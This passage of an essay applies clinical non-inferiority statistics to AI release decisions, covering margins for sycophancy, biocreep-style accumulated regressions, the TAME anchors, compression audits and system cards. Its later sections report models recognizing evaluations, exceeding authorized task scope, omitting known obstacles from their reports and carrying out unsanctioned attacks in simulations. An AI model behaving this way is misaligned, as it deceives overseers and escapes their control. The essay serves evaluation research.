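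Relative margins don't always give the more sensible answer. In POPular Genetics, which used a genetic test to choose heart patients' drugs, the investigators expected an event rate of 18.8% and set a margin of 2 points. They observed rates of 5.9% with standard care and 5.1% with the genetic test. The upper confidence bound on the increase in events was 0.7 points. Scaling the margin to the observed event rate reduced it to 0.6 points, so the genetic test failed even though its patients had fewer events. Greco and colleagues calculate that the trial would have needed almost 105,000 patients instead of 2,488. An increase of 0.7 points may well be tolerable in such a trial, whatever its relative size.

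The recalculation also uses the same data to set the margin and to test it, much as the shortcut in the running example does. Greco and colleagues acknowledge this statistical fault. Li and colleagues simulated switches from a difference to a ratio. Converting the margin with the observed control rate led to too many false passes with the ratio of success rates and too few with the ratio of failure rates. Converting it with the rate expected at the planning stage kept errors close to the intended 5%.

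A model developer is less likely to be surprised by the incumbent's rate, because it can test the incumbent before setting the margin. But the same problem arises if the developer later changes the evaluation and keeps the margin. Suppose a margin of 1 point suited prompts on which the incumbent scored 4%, and the developer replaces them with easier ones on which it scores 0.4%. The margin now allows a rate of 1.4%, three and a half times the incumbent's.

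### The FDA's stepped margins for antibiotics

In 1992 the FDA tried to solve the problem for antibiotics by making the margin depend on the cure rate. The better of the two drugs in the trial determined which margin applied:

| Cure rate of the better drug | Margin | Change in failure rate allowed at the bottom of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 10 points | 10% to 20% |
| 80% to 89% | 15 points | 20% to 35% |
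| 70% to 79% | 20 points | 30% to 50% |

The idea was reasonable, because a loss of 20 points is more serious when the standard drug fails in 10% of patients than when it fails in 30%. For cure rates from 70% to 90%, the steps allowed the failure rate to grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4. Above 90% the margin stayed at 10 points, so the factor kept rising and reached 3 at 95%. Most companies comparing antibiotics used these margins for several years.

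But the steps meant that a slightly worse standard drug could make a much worse new drug acceptable. If the standard drug cured 90% of patients, the new one could cure as few as 80%. If the standard drug cured 89%, the minimum dropped to 74%.

The rule also used the cure rate observed in the trial, so the margin depended partly on chance. Suppose a standard drug truly cures 90% of patients and a new one truly cures 80%, with 200 patients in each group. The new drug is exactly at the 10-point limit and should pass only 2.5% of the time. But in a little under half of such trials, the standard drug's measured cure rate will fall below 90%, and the margin will widen to 15 points. As a result, the new drug will pass about one in five across all trials.

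The FDA dropped the rule when it revised *Clinical Development and Labeling of Anti-Infective Drug Products* in February 2001. It told companies to propose and justify their own margins, and referred them to the E10 guideline on historical evidence of a drug's effect. The rule's steps had not accounted for that evidence. For an infection from which many patients recover untreated, a 20-point margin could exceed the drug's whole effect. Margins in antibiotic trials still range from 10 to 20 points, according to *Reserve antibiotics*, but they now depend on the infection, and regulators prefer 10 points.

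### Margins that follow a curve

Quartagno and colleagues proposed replacing a single margin with a non-inferiority frontier, a curve set in advance that gives the highest acceptable event rate for each possible rate under standard care. A fixed difference and a fixed ratio each define such a curve, as did the FDA's steps. Choosing a margin then means choosing the curve that best reflects what people would accept.

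Their example is OVIVA, a trial of oral against intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected intravenous treatment to fail in 5% of patients and would accept up to 10% with oral treatment, which let patients leave hospital earlier. Partway through the trial, the overall failure rate was 12.5%. Keeping the difference at 5 percentage points would have allowed 17.5% with oral treatment, and keeping the ratio at two would have allowed 25%. The investigators chose 20%, with the agreement of the trial's oversight committees and its ethics committee.

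The curve that Quartagno and colleagues favor gives almost the same answer, 19.5%. It keeps this quantity constant:

arcsin(√highest acceptable rate) − arcsin(√rate under standard care).

The arcsine formula has no obvious clinical meaning, but the uncertainty of a transformed rate is about the same whether the rate is 2% or 40%. A trial therefore keeps its planned chance of passing a good treatment even if the base rate differs from what was expected. With the difference, that chance in OVIVA would have fallen from 90% to below 60%. At the rates OVIVA expected, the arcsine scale needs 568 patients per group, more than the 400 needed for the difference but fewer than the 832 for the ratio. In a paired comparison of two models, the uncertainty also depends on how often both give bad replies to the same prompts, so the benefit is less certain.

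Investigators can also build a curve from clinical opinion. Quartagno, Chan and colleagues (2023) give an example in *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*, from D3, a trial that compared two drugs with three in children with HIV. The trial team expected treatment to fail in 12% of the control group and had a margin of 10 points. They rejected the arcsine curve because it would have required 32% more patients and the trial's funding was already fixed. After talking with clinicians, they kept the margin at 10 points for control rates of 9% or more, then lowered it smoothly to 8 points at a rate of 5% and 5 points at a rate of 1%.

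Reading the margin off the curve after seeing the control rate still lets chance influence the test. The D3 team therefore planned to use a stricter significance level whenever the control rate was low enough to change the margin. White and colleagues tried a similar rule on a trial designed like OVIVA. When the base rate was as expected, the rule lowered the chance of passing an equally good treatment only from 90% to 87%. But a treatment at the limit could still pass up to 4.7% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

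A model developer can avoid most of this difficulty by measuring the incumbent on a separate set of prompts, reading the margin off the curve, and declaring it in percentage points before testing the candidate. A panel could supply the curve by naming the highest candidate rate it would accept if the incumbent's rate were 0.1%, 1%, 4% and 20%. The panel would have to make more judgments, but the margin would remain usable as models and prompts change.

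### Combining the two scales

The odds ratio is another compromise. It compares the odds of the behavior, meaning bad replies divided by good ones, and it gives the same verdict whether the developer counts bad replies or good ones. To compare the options, suppose the developer chooses each margin so that it allows a rise from 4.0% to 4.8%. These are the highest rates each would allow for incumbents at other rates:

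| Margin | Incumbent at 0.1% | At 4% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 0.9% | 4.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% |
| 20% increase | 0.12% | 4.8% | 60% | No limit |
| Odds ratio of 1.21 | 0.12% | 4.8% | 54.8% | 91.6% |
| Arcsine | 0.26% | 4.8% | 52.0% | 91.1% |
| Stricter of 0.8 points and 20% | 0.12% | 4.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% |

For rare behaviors, an odds-ratio margin is nearly identical to a relative margin and requires just as many samples to test. For common behaviors, it is stricter than a relative margin, and it never allows an impossible rate such as 108%. But White and colleagues advise against it because people find odds hard to interpret. The arcsine margin lies between the absolute and relative margins at low and moderate rates, though it would still let a behavior at 0.1% become 2.6 times as common. In the running example, the candidate narrowly passes on the absolute and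 arcsine scales and narrowly fails on the relative and odds-ratio scales.

Greco and colleagues suggest that using both an absolute and a relative margin might be safest. If the developer requires a candidate to meet both a 1-point margin and a 20% margin, the relative margin is stricter when the incumbent's rate is below 5%, and the absolute margin is stricter above that. The candidate in the running example meets the absolute margin but not the relative one, so the developer would reject it. Requiring both protects users from large increases in common behaviors and from rare behaviors becoming several times more common, but it still takes as many prompts as the relative margin does, which was about 192,000 for a behavior at 0.1%.

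A minimum margin keeps the number of prompts manageable. The developer could allow an increase of 20% or 0.1 percentage points, whichever is larger, up to a maximum of 1 point. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, the minimum applies and the number of prompts needed falls to about 6,200, but the rate could double and still be within the margin. For rare behaviors that might kill someone, the developer should probably run the larger test or find prompts that provoke the behavior more often.

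If the developer tests a candidate against both the 20% margin and the 0.1-point floor and accepts it if it passes either, a harmful candidate gets two chances to pass. The developer can avoid this by measuring the incumbent beforehand, on separate prompts, to determine which limit applies. The allowance changes continuously with the incumbent's rate, so a tiny difference in that rate never produces a much larger allowance, as it can under the FDA's steps.

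## Whether to measure from the last version or a fixed one

A margin of 1 point or 20% is a distance from some earlier model's rate, and so far that model has always been the incumbent. But each candidate that passes becomes the next incumbent, so the reference moves with every release and small permitted losses can add up:

| Each update adds | Start | After 1 update | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
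| 0.5 points | 4.0% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| 10% of the current rate | 4.0% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

The rate more than doubles even though no single rise reaches 1 point. The proportional rises start smaller but compound, overtaking the others at the sixth update. The test does little to stop this, because with 10,000 prompts and a 3% discordance rate, a candidate whose true rate is half a point worse passes at a 1-point margin about 89% of the time.

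Harm-based margins have the same problem. If a developer tolerates 5 extra serious harms a week from each release, ten releases could add 50 a week to the 40 that the incumbent in the running example already causes.

The running example could be one step in such a series. If the release before the incumbent had a rate of 3.5%, the candidate's 4.5% is a full point higher. With a margin of 1 point, the candidate passes when measured from the incumbent but fails when measured from the earlier release.

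### Biocreep in drug trials

Clinical researchers call this kind of decline biocreep. Suppose a standard drug cures 10 percentage points more patients than a placebo, and regulators allow new drugs a margin of 5 points below the standard. A second drug could be 5 points worse than the first and become the new standard. A third could then be 5 points worse than the second, and so no better than the placebo. Gladstone and Vach (2014) report in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* that concern about biocreep among members of the US Congress prompted a government study of how the FDA used non-inferiority trials.

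To find out when biocreep happens, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of trials. Each chain began with a drug that beat placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which the new drug had to preserve half of the current standard's effect. Patients on placebo had events, such as deaths, 1.5 times as fast as patients on the first drug. A drug counted as ineffective if this ratio was 1.1 or less, and as harmful if it was below 1. These are the highest shares of chains that approved such a drug in the first two sets of simulations, which drew every new drug from a fixed pool:

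| A drug's effect from trial to trial | Ineffective drug approved | Harmful drug approved |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varied at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Weakened steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |

Biocreep was rare as long as the constancy assumption held. With five times as many events per trial, its rate fell from 6.0% to 1.0% when the assumption held, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when it failed.

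A chance overestimate of the first drug's effect made biocreep more likely because it gave later drugs more room to be worse. In one setting, the chains that later approved an ineffective drug had estimated the first drug's ratio at about 1.93, compared with 1.74 in the other chains and a true value of about 1.5.

The results also depended on where new drugs came from. In another setting, no chain approved an ineffective drug when new drugs came from a fixed pool, but 23% did when each new drug tended to be slightly weaker than the current standard. Language models are closer to the second case, because developers usually build a candidate from the incumbent or its recipe. If something in that recipe, such as training on users' approval, increases sycophancy, it will probably do so each time. Most of the simulations also had a safeguard that model releases lack. A new drug became the comparator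 only if its estimated effect was larger than the old one's, whereas a candidate model becomes the next incumbent just by being released.

Poorly run trials speed up the decline, because each drug that wrongly passes lowers the standard for the next. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

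There is less evidence that biocreep has actually happened. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 non-inferiority trials registered between 2000 and 2007. On average, the new treatments did better than the standard ones, so Beryl and Vach concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

Gladstone and Vach later reached a gloomier conclusion about the margins in 174 trials. Assuming that 69% of new treatments are truly worse than the standard, they found that in the median trial, a treatment that passes has a 56% chance of being worse. But 69% may be too high, given the earlier finding of a positive average, and their definition of "worse" includes losses too small to matter.

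Some fields still look vulnerable. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns that manufacturers test some heart stents and valves only against the previous generation, often with margins that allow more than 1.5 times the risk. Developers test successive language models in a similar way. *A victim of its own progress* (2026) raises the same concern about migraine drugs. It recommends basing margins partly on the reference drug's original placebo trials, which do not change as new drugs arrive.

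### Three anchors for a series of updates

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, a paper from December, study accumulating losses in systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts. A language model proposes a revised prompt, and an acceptance rule decides whether to deploy it. Under TAME's rule, the average score across several task categories must rise by a set amount, and no category may fall more than a fixed tolerance below a reference score, called the anchor. The tolerance plays the part of a tolerance margin. (Hamm and Zhang use "margin" for the required rise in the average.) They compare three anchors:

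1. The incumbent anchor is the current version's score, so it drops whenever a category gets worse.
2. The start anchor is the first version's score, and it never moves.
3. The record anchor is the best score any deployed version has reached in that category, so it can only rise.

Their main theorem limits the total loss under the start and record anchors. If every measured score is within ε of the true one, then however many updates the rule accepts,

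true score ≥ reference version's true score − tolerance − 2ε,

where the reference version is the first one for the start anchor and the best earlier one for the record anchor. The error counts twice because the reference may have scored too low and the candidate too high. In Hamm and Zhang's example, the tolerance is 2 points and errors can reach 5. The first version's true score is 80, but it measures 75, so the rule accepts anything that measures at least 73. A candidate whose true score is 68 measures 73 and passes. The loss is 12 points, or 2 + 5 + 5, and it can't grow, because the next candidate must also measure at least 73.

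TAME compares measured scores directly, so measurement error can allow a true loss larger than the tolerance. In a non-inferiority test against the first version, greater uncertainty would make it harder for the candidate to pass.

The incumbent anchor has no comparable limit, since ten accepted updates can cost ten times the tolerance. Hamm and Zhang illustrate this with two categories, exact measurement and a tolerance of 2 points. The first category rises from 50 to 80 over six updates. Each of the next 25 proposals then lowers it by 1.9 points and raises the second category by 3.5:

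| Anchor | Later proposals accepted | First category ends at | Average ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 32.5 | 65.0 |
| Start | 16 | 49.6 | 57.8 |
| Record | 1 | 78.1 | 45.8 |

The record anchor protects the first category but gives up most of the improvement in the average. This tradeoff might be worthwhile if the first category measured safe replies to people in crisis, but might not be if both categories were kinds of arithmetic.

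The guarantee also requires a lot of data. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations, which used a tolerance of 5 points, the theorem limits the loss to 54 points with 100 test items per category and to 8 points with 20,000.

### The prompt-editing experiment

Hamm and Zhang then tried the rules on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which both solved the tasks and rewrote its own system prompt. One prompt covered six categories, including multiplication, counting animals' legs and simple geometry. Each run started at an average score of 39% and made 50 decisions, with a tolerance of 5 points. A run lost a category if any deployed prompt scored more than 20 points below the starting prompt in that category. There were 15 runs per rule:

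| Rule | Runs that lost a category | Gain in average score | Edits accepted per run | Edits rejected by the anchor per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor, any measured gain | 7 | 44 points | 9.7 | none |
| No anchor, minimum gain | 6 | 40 points | 5.1 | none |
| Incumbent anchor | 0 | 34 points | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Start anchor | 0 | 37 points | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Record anchor | 0 | 34 points | 3.6 | 5.4 |

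Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category, compared with none of the 30 that used the start or record anchor. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs had recovered by the final prompt, so evaluating only the final prompt would have missed every loss.

The rules with anchors also required a minimum gain, so it is fairest to compare them with the second row. The start anchor lowered the average gain by about 3 points and the record anchor by about 6. The rule with the record anchor also rejected more than five edits per run that had passed the check on the average.

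These results don't favor the start anchor over the incumbent anchor, since neither lost a category. With only about four accepted edits per run, losses had little chance to accumulate. The evidence against the incumbent anchor comes from the simulations, which made 300 decisions per run. When edits that helped some categories often hurt others, the incumbent anchor lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, depending on the simulated problem, and the share grew with the number of decisions. The start and record anchors lost a category in less than 1% of runs.

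A developer could try to prevent losses from accumulating by keeping the incumbent anchor and allowing no loss. In the simulations, this worked but blocked most improvements. On one problem, the average rose 8 points under that rule, compared with 46 under the start anchor with a 5-point tolerance.

The experiment changed the model's prompts, not its weights. The proof doesn't depend on how a candidate is produced, so the limits should also hold for retrained models if the developer keeps measuring the same categories. The frequencies may differ, because retraining can change many behaviors that nobody measures and developers make far fewer than 300 release decisions.

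### Which version to measure from

The best reason to measure from the incumbent is that users will keep it if the developer rejects the candidate. Suppose the first version had a sycophancy rate of 4.0%, the limit is 5.0%, and the incumbent was released despite a rate of 5.1%. A candidate that also scores 5.1% but gives better medical advice would fail if measured from the first version. Rejecting it would leave users with just as much sycophancy and worse advice.

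Old versions are also harder to test against. The developer may have retired the hardware or software that ran them, and old test prompts may have leaked into training data or no longer resemble what users ask. Even if an old model still runs, it probably differs from the candidate on more prompts than the incumbent does, which makes the comparison less precise. If the old version and the candidate misbehave independently of each other, testing a candidate with no true regression at a margin of 1 point takes about 4,750 prompts instead of 1,855.

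However, measuring only from the last version gives developers an incentive to release more often. With a margin of 1 point, an update that raises the rate by 3 points would fail, but six updates that each raise it by half a point could all pass. Users may not notice any of the steps, and by the sixth, the original 4.0% model is no longer part of any comparison.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this choice for diagnostic software. An update had to improve either sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) without losing more than 5 points on the other. In one simulation the proposed updates slowly got worse. In another they improved for a while, then alternately declined and recovered. The figures are the final sensitivity:

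| Compared with | Updates that slowly worsen | Updates that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Measuring from the current version let the software get worse in the first simulation, and measuring from the first version lost much of the improvement in the second. A language model developer who had cut sycophancy from 12% to 4% would have the same problem with a fixed reference, since a 1-point margin measured from 12% would let the rate rise to 13%. Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations but badly in another, where the ranking of the models kept changing, because updates that were worse on average looked better at certain moments.

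The best version so far is a stricter reference than the first, but its measured rate tends to be lower than its true rate. Suppose ten versions all have a true rate of 4.0%, and the developer measures each on a different set of 10,000 prompts. The lowest of the ten results will be about 3.7% on average, so a 1-point margin from that result allows a rise of only 0.7 points above the true rate. Hamm and Zhang reduced this effect by setting each anchor one standard error below the measured score. A developer who still has the best version can also retest it alongside the candidate on new prompts.

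### An allowance spent across releases

As a compromise, a developer can keep a margin for each release, measured from the incumbent, and add a cumulative allowance, which limits the total rise since a named baseline release. Suppose the baseline is the 4.0% model, the margin is 1 point and the allowance is 2 points. The candidate in the running example passes with this margin and uses 0.5 points of the allowance, leaving 1.5. Three more updates like it would bring the rate to 6.0% and use up the rest. The developer would then have to reduce the behavior before releasing another model that increased it.

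Adding up each release's upper bound to track the total regression would be far too strict. With 10,000 prompts per release, ten updates with no true regression would have upper bounds of about 0.285 points on average, or 2.85 in total, which is more than the whole allowance. Adding up the estimates instead avoids that bias, but their errors accumulate, and after ten releases the standard error of the total is about 0.55 points. A direct comparison between the latest candidate and the baseline has a standard error of at most about 0.28 points when both rates are near 4%, so it's better to test the baseline, the incumbent and the candidate together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* similarly recommends testing every duration in one trial to find out how short a treatment can be, which avoids the creep that can occur when researchers shorten the treatment step by step.

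The developer must also decide whether improvements count as credit toward later regressions. With full credit, the allowance works like TAME's start anchor, and a behavior rate that fell from 4.0% to 2.0% could later rise to 6.0%. If the developer instead lowers the baseline after each confirmed improvement, the allowance works like the record anchor. A developer could lower the baseline for dangerous behaviors, such as confirming delusions, and give full credit for minor ones, such as excessive compliments.

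An allowance in points limits how far the rate can rise, but it doesn't limit the chance that repeated testing lets a bad update through. Feng and colleagues limit that risk separately. In their simulations, they capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of about 15 rounds. Each test counted toward the cap until it fell outside the window.

A developer will eventually need a new baseline, so no allowance can last forever. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that an automatic rule handle the updates in between. A review would be a good time to replace outdated prompts, as long as the developer first runs the old baseline on the new prompts. Otherwise, switching to easier prompts could hide a rise that had already happened.

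## What developers have declared and how they have decided

A margin or a cumulative allowance protects users only if the developer still applies it when an attractive candidate exceeds it. A developer can publish the number before testing the candidate, or it can publish nothing and leave the decision to reviewers who see all the results alongside the candidate's benefits and the impressions of people who tried it. The large developers appear to take the second approach.

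### The case for fixing the margin first

Once the results are known, either verdict is easy to defend. The upper bound in the running example is 0.785 points. A developer who wants to ship can cite retraining noise (a margin of 0.83 points) or the median of a panel (1 point). A critic can cite tolerated harm (0.5 points) or the need to keep 90% of an earlier improvement (0.7 points). All four margins have a sensible derivation, so a margin chosen at this stage doesn't constrain the verdict.

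Suppose a developer intends to use a margin of 0.5 points but is open to widening it to 1 point if the candidate fails. A candidate that is truly 0.5 points worse then passes about 89% of the time instead of 5%. The developer can publish a correctly calculated non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, and readers cannot tell that the margin changed.

Even honest people who have spent months on a candidate will find the arguments for releasing it more convincing than they would have a year earlier. The investigators of the INES fertility trial planned their analysis on one scale and reported it on another, which turned a fail into a pass. Developers also face commercial pressure. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models as soon as OpenAI cancelled a release.

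Publishing the margin in advance also protects the developer, because critics who dislike a release for other reasons can't condemn it by tightening the margin afterward.

### The case for leaving it to reviewers

A margin covers one behavior on one set of prompts, but the developer releases a whole model. Suppose a candidate's flattery rate rises by more than the 0.5-point margin, causing 5 more serious harms a week, while its better medical advice prevents 20. The candidate fails, and keeping the incumbent leads to 15 more serious harms a week than releasing the candidate would. Reviewers who could see both effects would release the candidate.

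Strict margins also reject many candidates by chance. With a margin of 0.7 points and 10,000 prompts, a candidate whose true regression is only 0.3 points fails about a quarter of the time. The problem grows with the number of tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists more than 15 evaluations of safety, health and alignment. A developer who enforced a margin on each would soon widen the margins or make exceptions.

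Using a fixed number also assumes that a score means the same thing from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts this. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so equal scores would mean that behavior had worsened. A candidate that behaves well because it recognizes the test could meet any margin even if the unwanted behavior becomes more frequent in real use.

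That argument supports letting reviewers reject a candidate that has met its margins, but not letting them accept one that has failed, since an unreliable test is no reason for leniency. The only reasons to accept a failed candidate are the update's benefits and the possibility that it failed by chance, and developers can allow for both in advance. The FDA already does something similar for drugs, treating M1 as nearly absolute and M2 as open to discussion. A developer could publish two margins, say 0.5 and 1 point. A candidate would pass if the upper bound on its regression were below 0.5 and be blocked if it were above 1. Anything in between, including the running example, would go to reviewers, who would have to publish their reasons.

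A margin fixed in advance can still be changed. The OVIVA investigators changed theirs openly partway through the trial, for a reason other than the new treatment's results.

### Singh's audit of compression claims

Stated margins would be most natural for compressed models. A company that stores a model's weights in fewer bits usually presents the result as a smaller copy of the same model, so a phrase like "negligible degradation" amounts to a claim that the difference is below some size. Singh's *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (August 2026) audits how often anyone states that size.

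Singh registered the procedure beforehand and collected 17 claims from three kinds of source: papers on compression methods, official model cards and vendors' documentation. One claim didn't meet the inclusion rule. Of the remaining 16:

- none stated a numerical margin in advance;
- none released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, although three released them for other tasks;
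- five reported too little for a reader to assess the numbers at all.

The missing question-by-question results matter because gains and losses cancel out in an average. Singh gathered 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their baselines from public records. Typically, the share of questions on which the two models differed was about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

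The number of questions needed to show equivalence depends on the margin. Singh calculates that a typical comparison on MMLU, a general knowledge test, needs 962 questions to establish equivalence within 3 points, 2,164 within 2 points and 8,656 within 1 point. If a vendor claims only "negligible" loss, without a margin, there is no way to determine whether a test of 500 questions was large enough to support the claim.

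The audit covers accuracy after compression, not sycophancy or hallucination after an update, and Singh presents the results as a description of these 16 sources, not the whole literature. Even if the sources were a random sample, finding no stated margins in 16 would be compatible with up to about 17% of all such claims stating one. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and a compressed model can be equivalent to the original even if nobody has shown it. The audit is therefore only indirect evidence about how the large developers decide on releases, though it would be surprising if margins were common in those decisions but absent from the claims that most obviously call for them.

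Singh's work also shows that a margin alone isn't enough. In a small side study of one model on one set of mathematics problems, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from each reply moved the measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. The replies themselves were identical. A developer who declares a margin but leaves the scoring rule open can still choose the verdict. Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should:

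1. declare a margin;
2. run the paired test at that margin;
3. report how many individual answers changed, beside the net difference;
4. compare the sample size with the number required;
5. release the result for each question.

For unwanted behavior, the developer would also need to name the prompts and the grader. Releasing every reply may be unwise if the prompts are attempts to obtain dangerous information, but the developer could release the grades without the replies, or give the replies to an outside assessor.

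Singh similarly recorded changes to the audit plan as dated amendments and reported whether the analyst's own decisions raised or lowered the headline result. Developers could do the same for margins. If a margin rose from 0.5 to 0.8 points, a dated amendment explaining the change would let readers judge the reason, especially if it was written before the test.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the usual evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no rate to compare with a margin. It released the update based on the user trial and later called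 this the wrong decision.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this episode. Margins on the behaviors OpenAI was measuring would not have stopped the update, and the testers noticed a problem just by talking to the model. But the reviewers also judged the evidence as a whole, as opponents of fixed margins recommend, and they let a favorable signal outweigh a warning. A sycophancy test with a margin would have made the warning harder to dismiss.

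OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It did not say how large a problem would have to be to block one.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025, describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for the previous two versions. The full card reports that GPT-5.2 Instant, the quicker version of the model, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed the drop partly to grader mistakes and partly to real failures on requests for illicit help. It released the model and said it would investigate.

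Checking the grader is sensible, but a developer who checks only bad results will bias the comparison. Suppose reviewers in the running example reread the 175 replies in which only the candidate showed the behavior, and find that the grader wrongly marked 40 of them. The regression falls from 0.5 points to

(135 − 125) / 10,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 points,

with an upper bound of about 0.37 points, and the candidate passes at a margin of 0.5. But the grader probably made similar mistakes with the incumbent. If the reviewers also reread the 125 replies in which only the incumbent showed the behavior, and find the same proportion of errors, the regression is 0.39 points, the upper bound is about 0.64, and the candidate fails. A plan written in advance would settle which replies the reviewers reread.

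### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the company's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the authorized scope of a task, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

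This decision suggests that the 2025 promise had some force, since OpenAI gave up a major release because of its model's behavior. But its public explanation included no rates and didn't describe the standard the model had to meet. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision, noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what its criteria meant, and asked for a way to find out how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the decision but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

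In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and compared both with GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in September. According to Mowshowitz's account of the company's overview, the new models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says this finding came from two tests, in which the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

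The two decisions are hard to compare. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra, although both had become worse at reporting their work honestly. The regression in GPT-6.2 may have been smaller, or the added instructions may have made it tolerable. GPT-6.1's readiness to exceed its authority may have decided the matter, or OpenAI may have been less willing to cancel a second release within two months. If OpenAI had announced a margin in September and published the rates for both models, outsiders could tell these explanations apart.

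A declared margin would have to specify whether the developer tests the candidate with instructions like those in Codex or without them. People who use the model in Codex get the lower rate of omissions, but a company that builds its own product on the model may not. With a single margin, the developer could rely on the lower rate in Codex and miss a higher rate elsewhere, so it would need to test each way of using the model separately.

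OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse rather than cancelling the models or releasing them unchanged. Mowshowitz judges that this partly solved the problem. Repairing a candidate is better than rejecting it if the repair works, but the developer must then retest it with new prompts. Barez warns, in the same Science Media Centre collection, that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the cause.

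A day before Jackson's article, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. According to Jackson, it did so at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If GPT-6 Astra were the reference, a later model could match it and show no regression while keeping that increase.

### How system cards describe regressions

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The overview of the GPT-6.2 card uses "similarly" to describe most of the alignment results but doesn't define how much worse a score could be and still count as similar. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra calls that model "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations, which could mean statistically significant or just noticeably better. It also reports a "Pareto improvement", meaning the model handled unsafe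 requests better without refusing more harmless ones. Strictly, a claim that neither measure got worse also needs a margin, because no finite test can rule out a very small decline.

The tests themselves change between cards. The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 covers deception toward users in sections on coding and on a broken search tool. The October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), keeps the search tool section but replaces the coding section with one on "blocker deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on blocker deception. There may be good reasons for the change, but a margin of 1 point for "deception" would mean little if the test behind it could change within a month, so a developer has to attach the margin to a named test.

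OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it. The revision clarified which alignment evaluations OpenAI had constructed after training and added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI dated the revision and made it public, and developers should do the same when they change a margin.

Google's model cards for Gemini have reported the change in each safety metric since the previous model instead of both models' rates. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on image prompts. Without both rates, a reader can check either an absolute or a relative margin, but not both. In the card for Gemini 3 Pro, later that year, Google wrote that it expects its automated results to vary and that staff had reviewed the apparent losses by hand and found that they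 were mostly either false alarms or not serious. It did not define how much variation is normal. Reviewers can judge severity, which a simple rate would miss, but outsiders have to trust their judgment.

Anthropic's 2025 cards for its Claude models were more informative about uncertainty, because they printed a margin of error beside the share of harmless replies. Such figures can still mislead someone comparing two versions. In the running example, the 95% intervals for the separate rates are

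- incumbent: 4.0% ± 0.38, or 3.6% to 4.4%;
- candidate: 4.5% ± 0.41, or 4.1% to 4.9%.

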